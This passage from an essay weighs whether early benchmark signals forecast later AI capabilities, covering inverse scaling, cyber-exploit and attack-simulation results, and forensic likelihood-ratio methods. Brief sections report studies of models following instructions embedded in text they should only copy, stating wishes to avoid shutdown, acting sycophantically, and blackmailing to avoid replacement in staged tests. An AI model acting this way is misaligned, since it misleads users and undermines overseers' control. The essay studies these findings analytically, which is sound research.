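Some of the downward trends reversed before GPT-4. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell and then rose as the models grew. It improved throughout the PaLM series on a seventh task and kept getting worse on the other four.

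They think many of the tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. One prize task inserts "not" into ordinary questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of what?" A model that has the knowledge but misses the "not" does worse than one that guesses, as with Wu and Lo's question about heat.

A forecaster might therefore test knowledge and negation separately and watch whether negation is catching up. Wei and colleagues warn that this wouldn't be a clean test, because the easier skill can both compete with the harder one and contribute to it. They also found that a single solved example in the prompt turned the four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped trends, so those declines had depended partly on the prompt.

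An upturn doesn't always mean success. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones on three of the six tasks with an upturn. GPT-4 gives a clearer test because it has results on six of the prize tasks, including Hindsight Neglect. It did well on four, had mixed results on one and did badly on one.

GPT-4 did badly on only one of the tasks, Memo Trap, in which the model must end a famous saying with a different word. For example, "Absence makes the heart grow" has to end in "heavy". Most series of models got steadily worse at this as they grew, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model and worse than guessing. The smaller models' results gave no sign that the ability would emerge, and it had not emerged by GPT-4. But their results had followed much the same curve on the tasks where larger models later improved.

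Sometimes the trend didn't measure an ability. In Modus Tollens, a test of logical deduction, small models scored near 100%, large ones near 0%, and then GPT-4 near 100%. But the right answer to every question was "Yes". A small model that tends to answer such prompts with "Yes" gets a perfect score without any logic, and a slight shift toward "No" can lower its score to zero. Including questions whose answer is "No" would have exposed this.

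Prompt Injection is the most relevant task here because it was scored by the log-likelihood of the correct continuation, not accuracy. The model had to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. If the last sentence was an instruction to list the Seven Dwarves, the model was supposed to copy that sentence. The log-likelihood of the correct continuation rose with scale up to about 10²¹ operations and then fell in every series. Small models couldn't copy the text, medium-sized ones could, and larger ones began to follow the instruction in it.

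The rise was a false alarm if the forecast outcome was that models would learn to copy safely, and a miss if the outcome was a security weakness, because the models seemed to be getting safer over that range. The same curve is therefore in two cells of the table. It is also a counterexample to the idea that a log-likelihood will continue its trend.

### Forecasts about behaviour

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used answer probabilities to measure traits that worry safety researchers. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, they had language models write 154 sets of test questions, then measured which answers models of up to 52 billion parameters preferred. One set tested whether a model's answers agreed with a user's stated opinions. Larger models agreed more, and on questions about philosophy and AI research the largest matched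 the user's view over 90% of the time. Larger models also more often gave answers expressing a wish to acquire resources and keep their goals. More training on human feedback made models more likely to give answers expressing a wish not to be shut down.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, did become a real problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews the later evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was widespread among models trained on human feedback, partly because human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. Other researchers found that models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

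The 2022 result correctly indicated the direction, but it is less impressive than it sounds. A model that agrees with the user 90% of the time is already sycophantic, so the result mostly showed that a visible trait would persist. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o replaced another version of the same model, so a trend across model sizes can explain very little about why it was so much worse than the version before it.

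Predictions about self-preservation are harder to score. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, 16 leading models worked as agents in invented companies and learned, for instance, that they were about to be replaced. Models from every developer sometimes did harmful things such as blackmail. This seems to match the wish for self-preservation that models had stated, but the researchers had built the scenarios so that the harmful act was nearly the only way for the model to avoid replacement or reach its goal. Nobody has shown that models that state the wish more often also act on it more often.

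The change of method also makes it difficult to compare results over time. Perez and colleagues looked at models' choices between two written answers. Anthropic has since tested 16 frontier models for self-preservation and for sycophancy toward delusional users, and it reports the share of generated conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. Any difference between the two sets of results could come entirely from the change of test. Checking the old forecast properly would require running both the 2022 questions and the newer conversations on the same set of old and new models.

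### From two browser exploits to 181

The sharpest recent change in a dangerous ability came in cybersecurity. In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model found 22 in two weeks. Anthropic then asked the model to turn the reported flaws into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. To succeed, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two successes, both in a test environment with some of the browser's normal protections removed.

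In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment on Anthropic's next model, Mythos Preview. It produced 181 working exploits and had 29 partial successes, in which it gained control of the processor's registers. If each model had made 300 attempts, the success rates would be 0.7% for Opus 4.6, which succeeded twice, and 60% for Mythos Preview. With only two successes, Opus 4.6's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.4%.

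A later benchmark shows that the jump wasn't limited to Firefox. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws in widely used software. With two hours per attempt, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 of the flaws and Mythos Preview on 157.

In its report on the Firefox work, Anthropic called the two successes "concerning" and warned that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long. The warning was right and worth acting on. But Anthropic didn't specify a model, date or success rate, so the warning would have counted as correct even if the jump had come a year later or the next model had succeeded 5% of the time.

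The warning may not have been a blind forecast either. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) published their account of the work, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, on March 6. Carlini and colleagues published theirs on April 7 and said it covered about a month of testing. All five people who wrote the March account also worked on the April one. They may have known little or nothing about the new model's results when they wrote the warning, but an outsider can't assume they knew nothing.

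The case fits the rule from the work on reinforcement learning that rare successes on a task a computer can check often become common. But according to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

Another Anthropic test gave much less warning. The company runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same results, with each causing roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the two lowest steps and gained full control ten times.

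Ten in 7,000 is only 0.14%. The earlier models' zeros are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.04%, so the jump from zero to ten may reflect an underlying rate only a few times higher than before. Even so, nothing in the Opus 4.6 results on this test would have led anyone to expect full control from the next model.

### The simulated network attack

AISI has tested many models on its 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which gives a longer series of results. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven of these models. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

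A straight line through those two numbers reaches all 32 steps in about 2030. If the count grows by a constant percentage instead, it reaches 32 in early 2027. Mythos Preview finished the attack in April 2026.

Much of that error comes from the token limit. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* used a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, at which Opus 4.6 already averaged 16 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview. The best attempt by any of the seven earlier models had also reached step 22, so the best run before April was about as good as the next leading model's average run. A forecaster who had followed the best runs at the higher limit would have been much less surprised. One pair of generations isn't enough to establish a rule, but the pattern is easy to check on the next pair.

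Early results on the institute's 7-step industrial attack gave less warning. The most recent models in the seven-model comparison averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past step 3. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested couldn't finish the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Whether a forecast about "Mythos Preview" was right would have depended on the version.

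By the end of the year, AISI had moved on to harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes another abrupt change. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, succeeded in every run they completed. Forecasters could not have predicted this from the earlier model's success count alone.

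### Whether anyone forecast the jump

AISI came closest to publishing a testable trend. It estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

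AISI had said that its curve was not a prediction, so strictly no forecast failed, but many people would have used it as one. AISI had also checked the curve's stability and found that leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Because this check only measures how much the curve depends on any one existing model, it couldn't show whether the next model would follow the curve, and here it made the trend look more dependable than it was.

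The size of the break is hard to measure with AISI's tasks because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest every time. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) avoids this problem by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, some of them new and harder. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. On that estimate, someone extending the trend would have expected the ability Mythos Preview had in April to arrive in about November. That forecast would have been useful for many purposes, but not for a developer deciding whether to have safeguards ready in spring.

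Epoch AI also found that the jump was mainly in writing exploits. Earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, so it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding them for the same money. A forecaster who treated "hacking" as one ability would have combined finding flaws, which models already did well, with writing exploits, an ability that was about to appear.

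These comparisons all count successes, crashes or steps, and none measures the probability the earlier model gave to a correct exploit. The cyber cases therefore support looking for rare successes and good partial runs, but they do not show whether log-likelihood would have given an earlier warning.

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, published in May 2026, Cheng and colleagues made a forecast that is still being tested. They expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. People can score this forecast once they agree on what "widely available" means. AISI was more cautious in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, but declined to say whether they would repeat the jump of April 2026.

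### Biology

Biology has no public series as clear as these. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds rapid improvement in every domain the institute tests, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. But rising scores on biology questions aren't the same kind of evidence as a completed attack. Evaluators can run a simulated intrusion hundreds of times and count how often it works. The biological equivalent would need people, materials and a laboratory, and nobody can responsibly run it. Evaluators instead test knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and many models answer some of those questions correctly without being dangerous.

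In February 2025, OpenAI warned in the safety report for its Deep Research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to get there soon. In July it began to treat a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached that level. It called this a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

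So the company that made the forecast also decided that it had come true, without a test that could have shown it was wrong. That decision may well have been sensible, but the case can't be counted in any of the four cells of a track record.

### The record so far

| Case | Early signal | Forecast before the result? | Later result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Low but rising pass rates | Yes, with numbers | GPT-4 close to forecast in most groups | Correct alarm |
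| Hindsight Neglect | Falling accuracy | No | GPT-4 scored 100% | Miss |
| Modus Tollens | Falling accuracy, on a flawed test | No | GPT-4 near 100% | Miss |
| Memo Trap | Falling accuracy | No | GPT-4 worse than guessing | Correct silence |
| Prompt Injection (copying the text) | Rising log-likelihood | No | Larger models got worse | False alarm |
| Sycophancy | Rising preference for agreeing | Direction only | Common in later assistants | Correct alarm, but already visible |
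| Self-preservation | Rising stated wish | Direction only | Harmful acts in staged tests | Unclear |
| Browser exploits | Two successes in several hundred | Direction only, perhaps not blind | 181 successes | Correct alarm |
| Company network attack | Rising steps, best run 22 of 32 | No | 3 of 10 attempts finished | Correct alarm |
| Industrial attack | At most 3 of 7 steps | No | 3 of 10 attempts finished | Miss |
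| Zero Energy | No successes | No | Every completed run succeeded | Miss on success count |
| Help with biological threats | Rising test scores | Direction only | Developer took precautions | Can't be scored |

Only the first row has a numerical forecast that someone registered before the later model was finished. The others are either warnings about direction or trends that people examined afterwards. The rows also aren't independent. Three of the cyber cases concern versions of Mythos Preview, so they largely record the same event.

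### Why the published cases flatter the method

The table has one false alarm, from a contest about models getting worse. False alarms may be more common than the table suggests, because a rising signal that leads to nothing is a dull result that few people write up.

Selective publication can make early signals look much more reliable than they are. Suppose 100 tasks show a rising signal and later models succeed on 39 of them, the same share as the tasks that scaled reliably in the survey by Lourie and others. If researchers publish 30 of the 39 successes and 3 of the 61 failures, a reader will see later models succeed in 30 of 33 cases, or 91%. The reader can't correct for this without knowing how many tasks the researchers looked at.

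The prize tasks have the opposite bias. Entrants had to show that performance fell on GPT-3 models, and the judges picked the clearest falls. When people select the most extreme trends, some will weaken in the next set of models by chance alone. McKenzie and colleagues guarded against this by also testing private models that entrants couldn't see, which rules out the least robust trends. But a high rate of reversal among 11 winners is still weak evidence of how often falling trends reverse in general.

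The choice of dangerous tasks introduces a bias too. Evaluators tend to write a new test when models have nearly solved the old one. Anthropic started its Firefox work after Opus 4.5 had nearly solved the CyberGym benchmark, and AISI built Zero Energy after models had finished its first simulation. Such tests are just beyond what current models can do, so the next generation is more likely to pass them than a task chosen at random. If these tests suggest that dangerous abilities usually follow within a generation or two, that is partly a result of how evaluators design them.

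To build a fair record, a forecaster would start with a fixed list of tasks, including many they expect the next model to fail, assign a probability to each, and promise to publish every result. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training large models, and that it hoped others in the field would do the same. The failures on such a list would be as valuable as the successes, because the published cases lack failures.

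## Grading the evidence by the standards of forensic science

The published cases include too few failures to show how often the signal rises but the capability doesn't follow, so it is hard to say how strongly a rising signal supports a forecast. Courts have the same problem with footprints. A print that matches the defendant's shoe is strong evidence if few other shoes would leave it, but very weak evidence if half the shoes in town would. Forensic scientists have rules for stating how strong such evidence is, and most of these rules also apply to capability forecasts.

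The forecasts described so far came with correlations, error ranges or general warnings, but no forensic grades. This section grades them by the forensic rules and does not describe how AI evaluators work.

### Two hypotheses and a ratio

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, or ENFSI, published a guideline in 2015 on how scientists should report the strength of their findings to courts. It asks them to compare at least two hypotheses, usually the prosecution's account and the defence's. The scientist estimates how probable the finding would be under each account and divides one probability by the other. For a capability forecast, this gives the evidential likelihood ratio:

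evidential likelihood ratio = P(finding | the later model will have the ability) ÷ P(finding | it will not)

Evidence has to be weighed against more than one hypothesis. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for lawyers, give the example of gunshot residue on a suspect's hands. The residue is consistent with the suspect having fired a gun, but a court learns nothing from that until someone asks how probable the residue would be if the suspect had only stood near the shooting. Similarly, a rising log-likelihood is consistent with later models gaining the ability, but also with models that keep improving and never succeed.

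A person uses the ratio to update their opinion by Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds. A probability of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67.

posterior odds = prior odds × evidential likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers the finding, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. According to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), the statistician Dennis Lindley laid the groundwork for this approach in forensic science in 1977. The expert supplies only the ratio, while the prior odds are left to the judge or jury because they depend on all the other evidence in the case.

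*If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012) works through the calculation in an English murder case, R v T. An examiner compared marks at the scene with Nike trainers from the defendant's house. About 20% of the shoes in his laboratory's database had the same sole pattern. He estimated that 10% of shoes would be in the right size range and that half would show similar wear. Damage to the soles barely affected the result. If some other shoe had left the marks, the probability of such a match was 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 100. If the defendant's trainers had left them, a match was almost certain. The ratio of the two probabilities was about 100, so a juror who began with odds of 1 to 10 that the trainers had left the marks would end with odds of 10 to 1.

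The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the alternative the scientist chooses. ENFSI warns against choosing one to make the ratio as large as possible, and gives "he has nothing to do with it" as an example that can do this. A capability forecaster could make the same mistake by comparing "the next model will succeed" with "the models are learning nothing about this task". A rising log-likelihood would be very improbable if the models were learning nothing, so the ratio would be huge. But hardly anyone believes that alternative. The alternative that matters is that the models are learning about the task but the next one will still fail.

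### Putting the ratio into words

The ENFSI guideline includes an illustrative scale for turning ratios into words. Laboratories may choose other terms, but each should use the same scale for every kind of evidence. The last column below shows how the ratio changes the probability of a hypothesis that started at 1%.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first hypothesis over the alternative | Weight in decibans | A 1% probability becomes |
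|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 1% |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | 3 to 10 | 2% to 9% |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | 10 to 20 | 9% to 50% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | 20 to 30 | 50% to 91% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | 30 to 40 | 91% to 99% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | 40 to 60 | 99% to 99.99% |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Above 60 | Above 99.99% |

When the ratio is below one, the same words describe support for the alternative, so a ratio of 1/50 means moderate support for the view that the later model will fail.

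The decibans come from an older way of expressing the same ratio. *List of Properties*, a paper that the US National Security Agency released in 2011, credits the mathematician Alan Turing with calling the ratio the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis. Its logarithm is the weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, considered almost as important as probability itself. A deciban is a tenth of a unit of the base-10 logarithm, so a ratio of 10 weighs 10 decibans and a ratio of 100 weighs 20. Decibans are useful because the weights of independent findings can be added. In the shoe case, the pattern weighs 7 decibans, the size 10 and the wear 3, for a total of 20.

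In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) recommends a more cautious scale for findings with limited data. A ratio between about 1 and 3 counts as no help in choosing between the hypotheses. From 3 to 10, the findings are "slightly more probable" under one than under the other, and from 10 to 100 they are "more probable". The Regulator also forbids working backwards from words to a number, so a forecaster who thinks the evidence is "moderate" can't then give it a ratio of 50.

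There is now also an international standard, ISO 21043-4 (*Forensic sciences*, Part 4, 2025), for interpreting findings in every forensic discipline, whether the opinion comes from a person's judgement or a statistical model. Laboratories must have documented methods that suit the intended use, and should have validation studies to support them. They must justify and record any departure from the method. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, quote the clause on likelihood ratios, which requires the examiner to assess how probable the observations are under each of two hypotheses and take the ratio. With more than two hypotheses, the examiner does this for each pair.

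### Why the answer margin is a different ratio

A model's answer margin is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so it is easy to confuse with the weight of evidence. Suppose a model has a margin of 2 on a multiple-choice question about breaking into servers. Since e² is about 7.4, the model gives the right answer about 7 times the probability of the best wrong one. This ratio shows which option the existing model will choose, but it does not mean that a later model is seven times more likely to be able to break into a server.

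The two ratios can differ in either direction. Suppose the smaller models had an average margin of 2 on such questions in nine out of ten past model families whose next model could break in, and in nine out of ten whose next model couldn't. The evidential likelihood ratio is then 1, so the margin of 2 doesn't help forecast break-ins.

When a margin rises from −3 to −1, the right answer is still only 0.37 times as probable as its strongest rival, so the model gets the question wrong. But if margins rose this far before 80% of later successes and only 10% of later failures, the rise would have an evidential ratio of 8.

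A forecaster can measure a margin from one run of one model, but to estimate an evidential likelihood ratio, they need a record of many past tasks, with the weaker models' signal on each task and whether the later model succeeded.

### Counting the tasks that never took off

In an example with invented counts, a forecaster collects 100 tasks that a series of small models failed, and records for each task whether the log-likelihood of the right answer and the answer margin rose with each increase in model size. A larger model that the forecaster named in advance then solves 40 of the tasks.

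| Signal in the small models | Among the 40 tasks later solved | Among the 60 not solved | Evidential likelihood ratio | Share later solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood rises | 36 | 30 | 1.8 | 55% |
| Log-likelihood does not rise | 4 | 30 | 0.2 | 12% |
| Answer margin rises | 24 | 6 | 6 | 80% |
| Answer margin does not rise | 16 | 54 | 0.44 | 23% |

The log-likelihood rose before 90% of the successes (36 of 40) and 50% of the failures (30 of 60), a ratio of 1.8. Multiplying the prior odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, by 1.8 gives posterior odds of 1.2, which is a probability of 55%. The margin rose before 60% of the successes and 10% of the failures, a ratio of 6, which gives posterior odds of 4 to 1 and a probability of 80%.

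On the ENFSI scale, the ratio of 1.8 is below the band for weak support, which starts at 2. The ratio of 6 is weak support. It raises the chance of success to 80% here, but from a starting forecast of 40%. If the next model solves only 5% of dangerous tasks of some kind, the same rise in the margin takes the chance to 24%, and the same rise in log-likelihood takes it to 9%.

The rows where the signal did not rise matter as much. The log-likelihood rises on most tasks, so a rise is a poor warning, but in this example the lack of a rise is more reassuring than it is for the margin. The log-likelihood is five times as likely not to rise when the later model goes on to fail as when it goes on to succeed. For the margin, that ratio is only 2.25, because the margin stayed flat or fell before 16 of the 40 successes. A forecaster could sensibly use the margin to raise concern and the log-likelihood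 to lower it.

Suppose instead that the forecaster had studied only the 40 tasks that the larger model solved, and had correctly found that log-likelihood rose before 90% of these successes. The forecaster could not calculate the ratio from this finding, even though it would sound like strong evidence, because the ratio also depends on the 60 failures. If log-likelihood had risen before only 3 of the failures, the ratio would be 18, but if it had risen before 54 of them, the ratio would be 1 and the signal would be useless.

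The denominator of the ratio comes entirely from tasks whose scores never rose sharply, so the ratio can't be calculated from the published cases. This is also why the sceptic's complaint in the 2022 forum dispute, that the plots left out tasks with flat scores, was so damaging.

A record like this also has to set the date at which an unsolved task counts as a failure. Suppose a still larger model solves ten more of the 60 tasks a year later, and log-likelihood had risen on nine of those ten. The ratio for log-likelihood then goes up from 1.8 to 2.1. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to the named model and the second to the model after it.

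### What a clean record can establish

Even a perfect record would support only a modest likelihood ratio. Suppose the margin had risen before all 40 successes and none of the 60 failures. By the 3/n rule, zero false alarms in 60 cases is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. The record therefore establishes a ratio of only about 20, which ENFSI would call moderate support, although dividing by the observed rate of zero would give an infinite ratio. If the margin had risen before only 60% of the successes, and still before none of the failures, the ratio would be about 12.

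If a signal precedes every success, establishing a likelihood ratio of 100, where moderately strong support begins, would take about 300 negative cases without a false alarm. Establishing a ratio of 1,000 would take about 3,000. The Regulator thinks a single observation is unlikely to have a ratio above 1,000 without a relevant, high-quality data set.

The invented ratio of 6 is also uncertain, because it depends on only six false alarms. Its 95% interval runs from about 2.7 to 13, so the chance of success after a rising margin could be anywhere from 64% to 90%, even if the prior of 40% is right. The interval for the log-likelihood's ratio is narrower, at about 1.4 to 2.4.

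Forensic scientists disagree about whether anyone should ever treat the denominator as zero. Kotsoglou and Biedermann criticise a clause in ISO 21043-4 that lets an examiner give a categorical opinion, such as that a bullet came from one particular gun, if the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any alternative. No examiner can test every other gun in the world, so an examiner who gives such an opinion dismisses most of the alternatives without looking at them and rounds a small probability down to zero. One defence of the clause is that its condition is so severe that careful examiners will almost never meet it. Kotsoglou and Biedermann think this is idealistic, because examiners still have to judge for themselves whether the condition is met.

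The same objection applies to a developer who calls a dangerous ability impossible because no model with a flat signal has later acquired it. That claim would have to hold for every way a later model might differ from those in the record, including training methods invented after the forecaster compiled it.

### When a ratio deserves trust

A ratio from past cases applies to a new case only if the cases are alike. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) want laboratories to validate their methods under the conditions of real casework. For a capability forecast, those conditions are long tasks with tools, attempted by models that have completed post-training. Even an accurate ratio from short questions put to pretrained models may not hold for such tasks.

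ENFSI distinguishes between hypotheses about where a trace came from and hypotheses about what somebody did. Under a rule that fits this problem well, an examiner who lacks data on what somebody did may not simply answer the easier question of where the trace came from instead. In one of ENFSI's examples, the police find a large amount of DNA on a suspect's hands after an alleged assault. Nobody disputes whose DNA it is, but the suspect says it got there through ordinary social contact. The likelihood ratio for whose DNA it is could be enormous, and a court might take it for strong evidence of the assault, although it has almost no bearing on how the DNA got there.

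Capability forecasters face the same temptation, because they have plenty of data on whether models know facts about computer security and very little on whether models can carry out an intrusion. Even when the finding is a rising margin on a quiz, the hypotheses should be that the later model will or will not be able to carry out an intrusion. The likelihood ratio will then be much smaller, and perhaps impossible to estimate, but it will measure how strongly the finding supports a forecast of that capability.

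Error rates limit how high the ratio can be. In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president, argued that courts should not rely on a method for matching marks or prints until studies have measured how often it is wrong. The Isaac Newton Institute hosts a guide for courts under which forensic scientists should also try to quantify contamination and false positives, once reliable rates exist. Suppose a DNA profile would match a random stranger one time in a billion, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand tests. The ratio for a reported match then can't be much above 1,000, because nearly all false matches come from the laboratory's mistakes.

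In capability forecasting, a test question that leaked into the training data is like a contaminated sample. If leaks make the margin rise on 2% of the tasks that later models fail, the likelihood ratio for a rising margin can't exceed 50, even if the signal is otherwise perfect.

The numbers also need calibration, which means that findings with a stated ratio of 6 should in fact turn up six times as often before successes as before failures. Forensic researchers often test this with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. It uses cases whose true answers are known:

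Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over the successes + average of log₂(1 + LR) over the failures]

LR is the ratio the forecaster stated for each case. A high ratio adds little to the score if the later model succeeded and a lot if it failed. A perfect forecaster scores 0. A forecaster who always gives a ratio of 1 provides no information and scores 1, so a score above 1 is worse than providing none.

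In the invented record, a forecaster who uses the log-likelihood and states the ratios in the table scores 0.85, and one who uses the margin scores 0.79. The gap is smaller than the ratios of 1.8 and 6 suggest because Cllr also measures reassurance, which the log-likelihood provides better. If the second forecaster exaggerates and states a ratio of 600 whenever the margin rises, the score becomes 1.04. The signal is the same, but the penalty for the six false alarms is now so large that people would be better off ignoring the forecasts.

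These scores are slightly too favorable to both forecasters because they use the same 100 tasks that produced the ratios. A proper check would use new tasks. *A guideline for the validation of likelihood ratio methods* sets out a protocol for validating forensic methods. The Regulator recommends testing examiners on cases where only the testers know the truth, if possible without telling the examiners that it is a test. Concealing the test is hard in a laboratory, but forecasters can get most of the benefit by submitting their ratios before the larger model exists.

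Forensic science does not always meet its own standards. Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, writes that most branches still rely on human perception and subjective judgement, and that their systems often lack empirical validation. The rules are worth borrowing, but forecasters should not assume that a forensic-sounding grade makes a forecast reliable.

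### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios is valid only when the findings are independent. The Regulator warns that experts who overlook this will count the same evidence twice and overstate its strength. This mistake is easy to make with the two signals in the invented record. Multiplying their ratios, 1.8 and 6, gives 10.8, which moves the evidence from weak to moderate and raises the chance of success from 80% to 88%.

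But the margin is calculated from the log-likelihood of the right answer, so the two are related. Suppose the log-likelihood rose on all 30 tasks where the margin rose. Then the tasks with both signals are the same 30 tasks, 24 successes and 6 failures. The ratio for both signals together is still 6, so the rising log-likelihood adds no evidence once the forecaster knows that the margin rose.

Tasks can also depend on one another. Scores on a hundred questions from one benchmark may rise and fall together across a family of models because the models all had the same training data. If the 60 failures were really six groups of ten near-identical tasks, a record with no false alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%, and it would establish a ratio of about 2.5 instead of 20.

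### Turning the probability round

The most common mistake with these ratios is to confuse the probability of the finding given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the finding. Statisticians call this transposing the conditional, and lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy. In the invented record, log-likelihood rose before 90% of the successes, but the chance of success after a rise is 55%, not 90%.

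Even people who know about the error find it hard to avoid. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, point out that the Court of Appeal made it in R v T, although the same court had condemned it in earlier cases. The Regulator suggests that experts include a standard warning in their reports that a high level of support for one hypothesis doesn't by itself make it more likely than the other. A forecast could carry the same warning, because a finding with a ratio of 6 in favour of a later ability still leaves that ability improbable if its prior probability was 1%.

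### The objection from R v T

The footwear examiner in R v T did not tell the jury about his ratio of 100. He said there was "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the defendant's trainers had made the marks, a phrase from his laboratory's version of the verbal scale. The jury convicted, but in 2010 the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction, partly because he had not disclosed how he reached his opinion.

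The court also held that a mathematical approach is "only as good as the reliability of the data used", and that footwear examiners didn't have reliable enough data to calculate probabilities. It accepted likelihood ratios for DNA, where the statistics are good, and possibly in other fields with a firm statistical base. The judges doubted, in a passage StatsChat (2011) quotes, that a formula could make an opinion logical or balanced when the data were so uncertain and could produce such different results.

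The figures in the case show how much the result depends on the choice of data. The examiner based his figure of 20% for the sole pattern on shoes that had passed through his own laboratory. Under cross-examination, he said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that pattern over roughly a decade, while people in the United Kingdom had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. The periods don't match, but a rough estimate is that 0.3% of sports shoes had the pattern. Replacing 20% with that estimate raises the ratio from 100 to more than 7,000, and the support from the border of "moderate" to "strong". Neither data set is obviously the right one, because shoes that reach a forensic laboratory may resemble those at crime scenes more than the nation's shoes do. The sales figures also left out counterfeits and one large chain of shops.

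This objection is serious for capability forecasts, because their data are worse. There is no agreed population of dangerous tasks, and the share that later models solve depends on who chose the tasks. The ratio can also shift with that choice, since a signal may behave differently on tasks that are nearly solvable. Reporting a figure like 6 could make a guess look better supported than it is.

Redmayne and colleagues agree with the court about transparency and sound data, but disagree about abandoning the ratios. At one point the court seemed to prefer that an examiner say only that the shoes "could have made" the marks. They reply that this is true of every shoe with a matching sole, and that jurors may wonder why the prosecution mentions it unless it means that the shoes probably did make them. Jurors in the earlier murder trial of Barry George heard about a particle of gunshot residue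 in his pocket. It emerged on appeal that the particle was as likely to be there if he hadn't fired the gun as if he had. The likelihood ratio was 1, and stating it would have shown jurors that the evidence was worthless.

They also argue that without numbers, one expert's "moderate" may be another's "very strong", and nobody can check either. Critics could examine the calculation in R v T in detail because the examiner had broken it down into pattern, size, wear and damage. The court could object to his 20% figure only because he had stated it. In another reply, *Evidence evaluation*, Berger, Buckleton and colleagues (2011) worried that people would read the judgment as a rejection of logical reasoning about evidence.

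English courts have since been less strict. In R v Dlugosz (2013), defendants argued that an expert may not assess the significance of DNA findings without statistics on how often such a match would occur by chance. The court rejected this argument, citing R v T, and held that the lack of a reliable statistical basis does not automatically rule out such an opinion.

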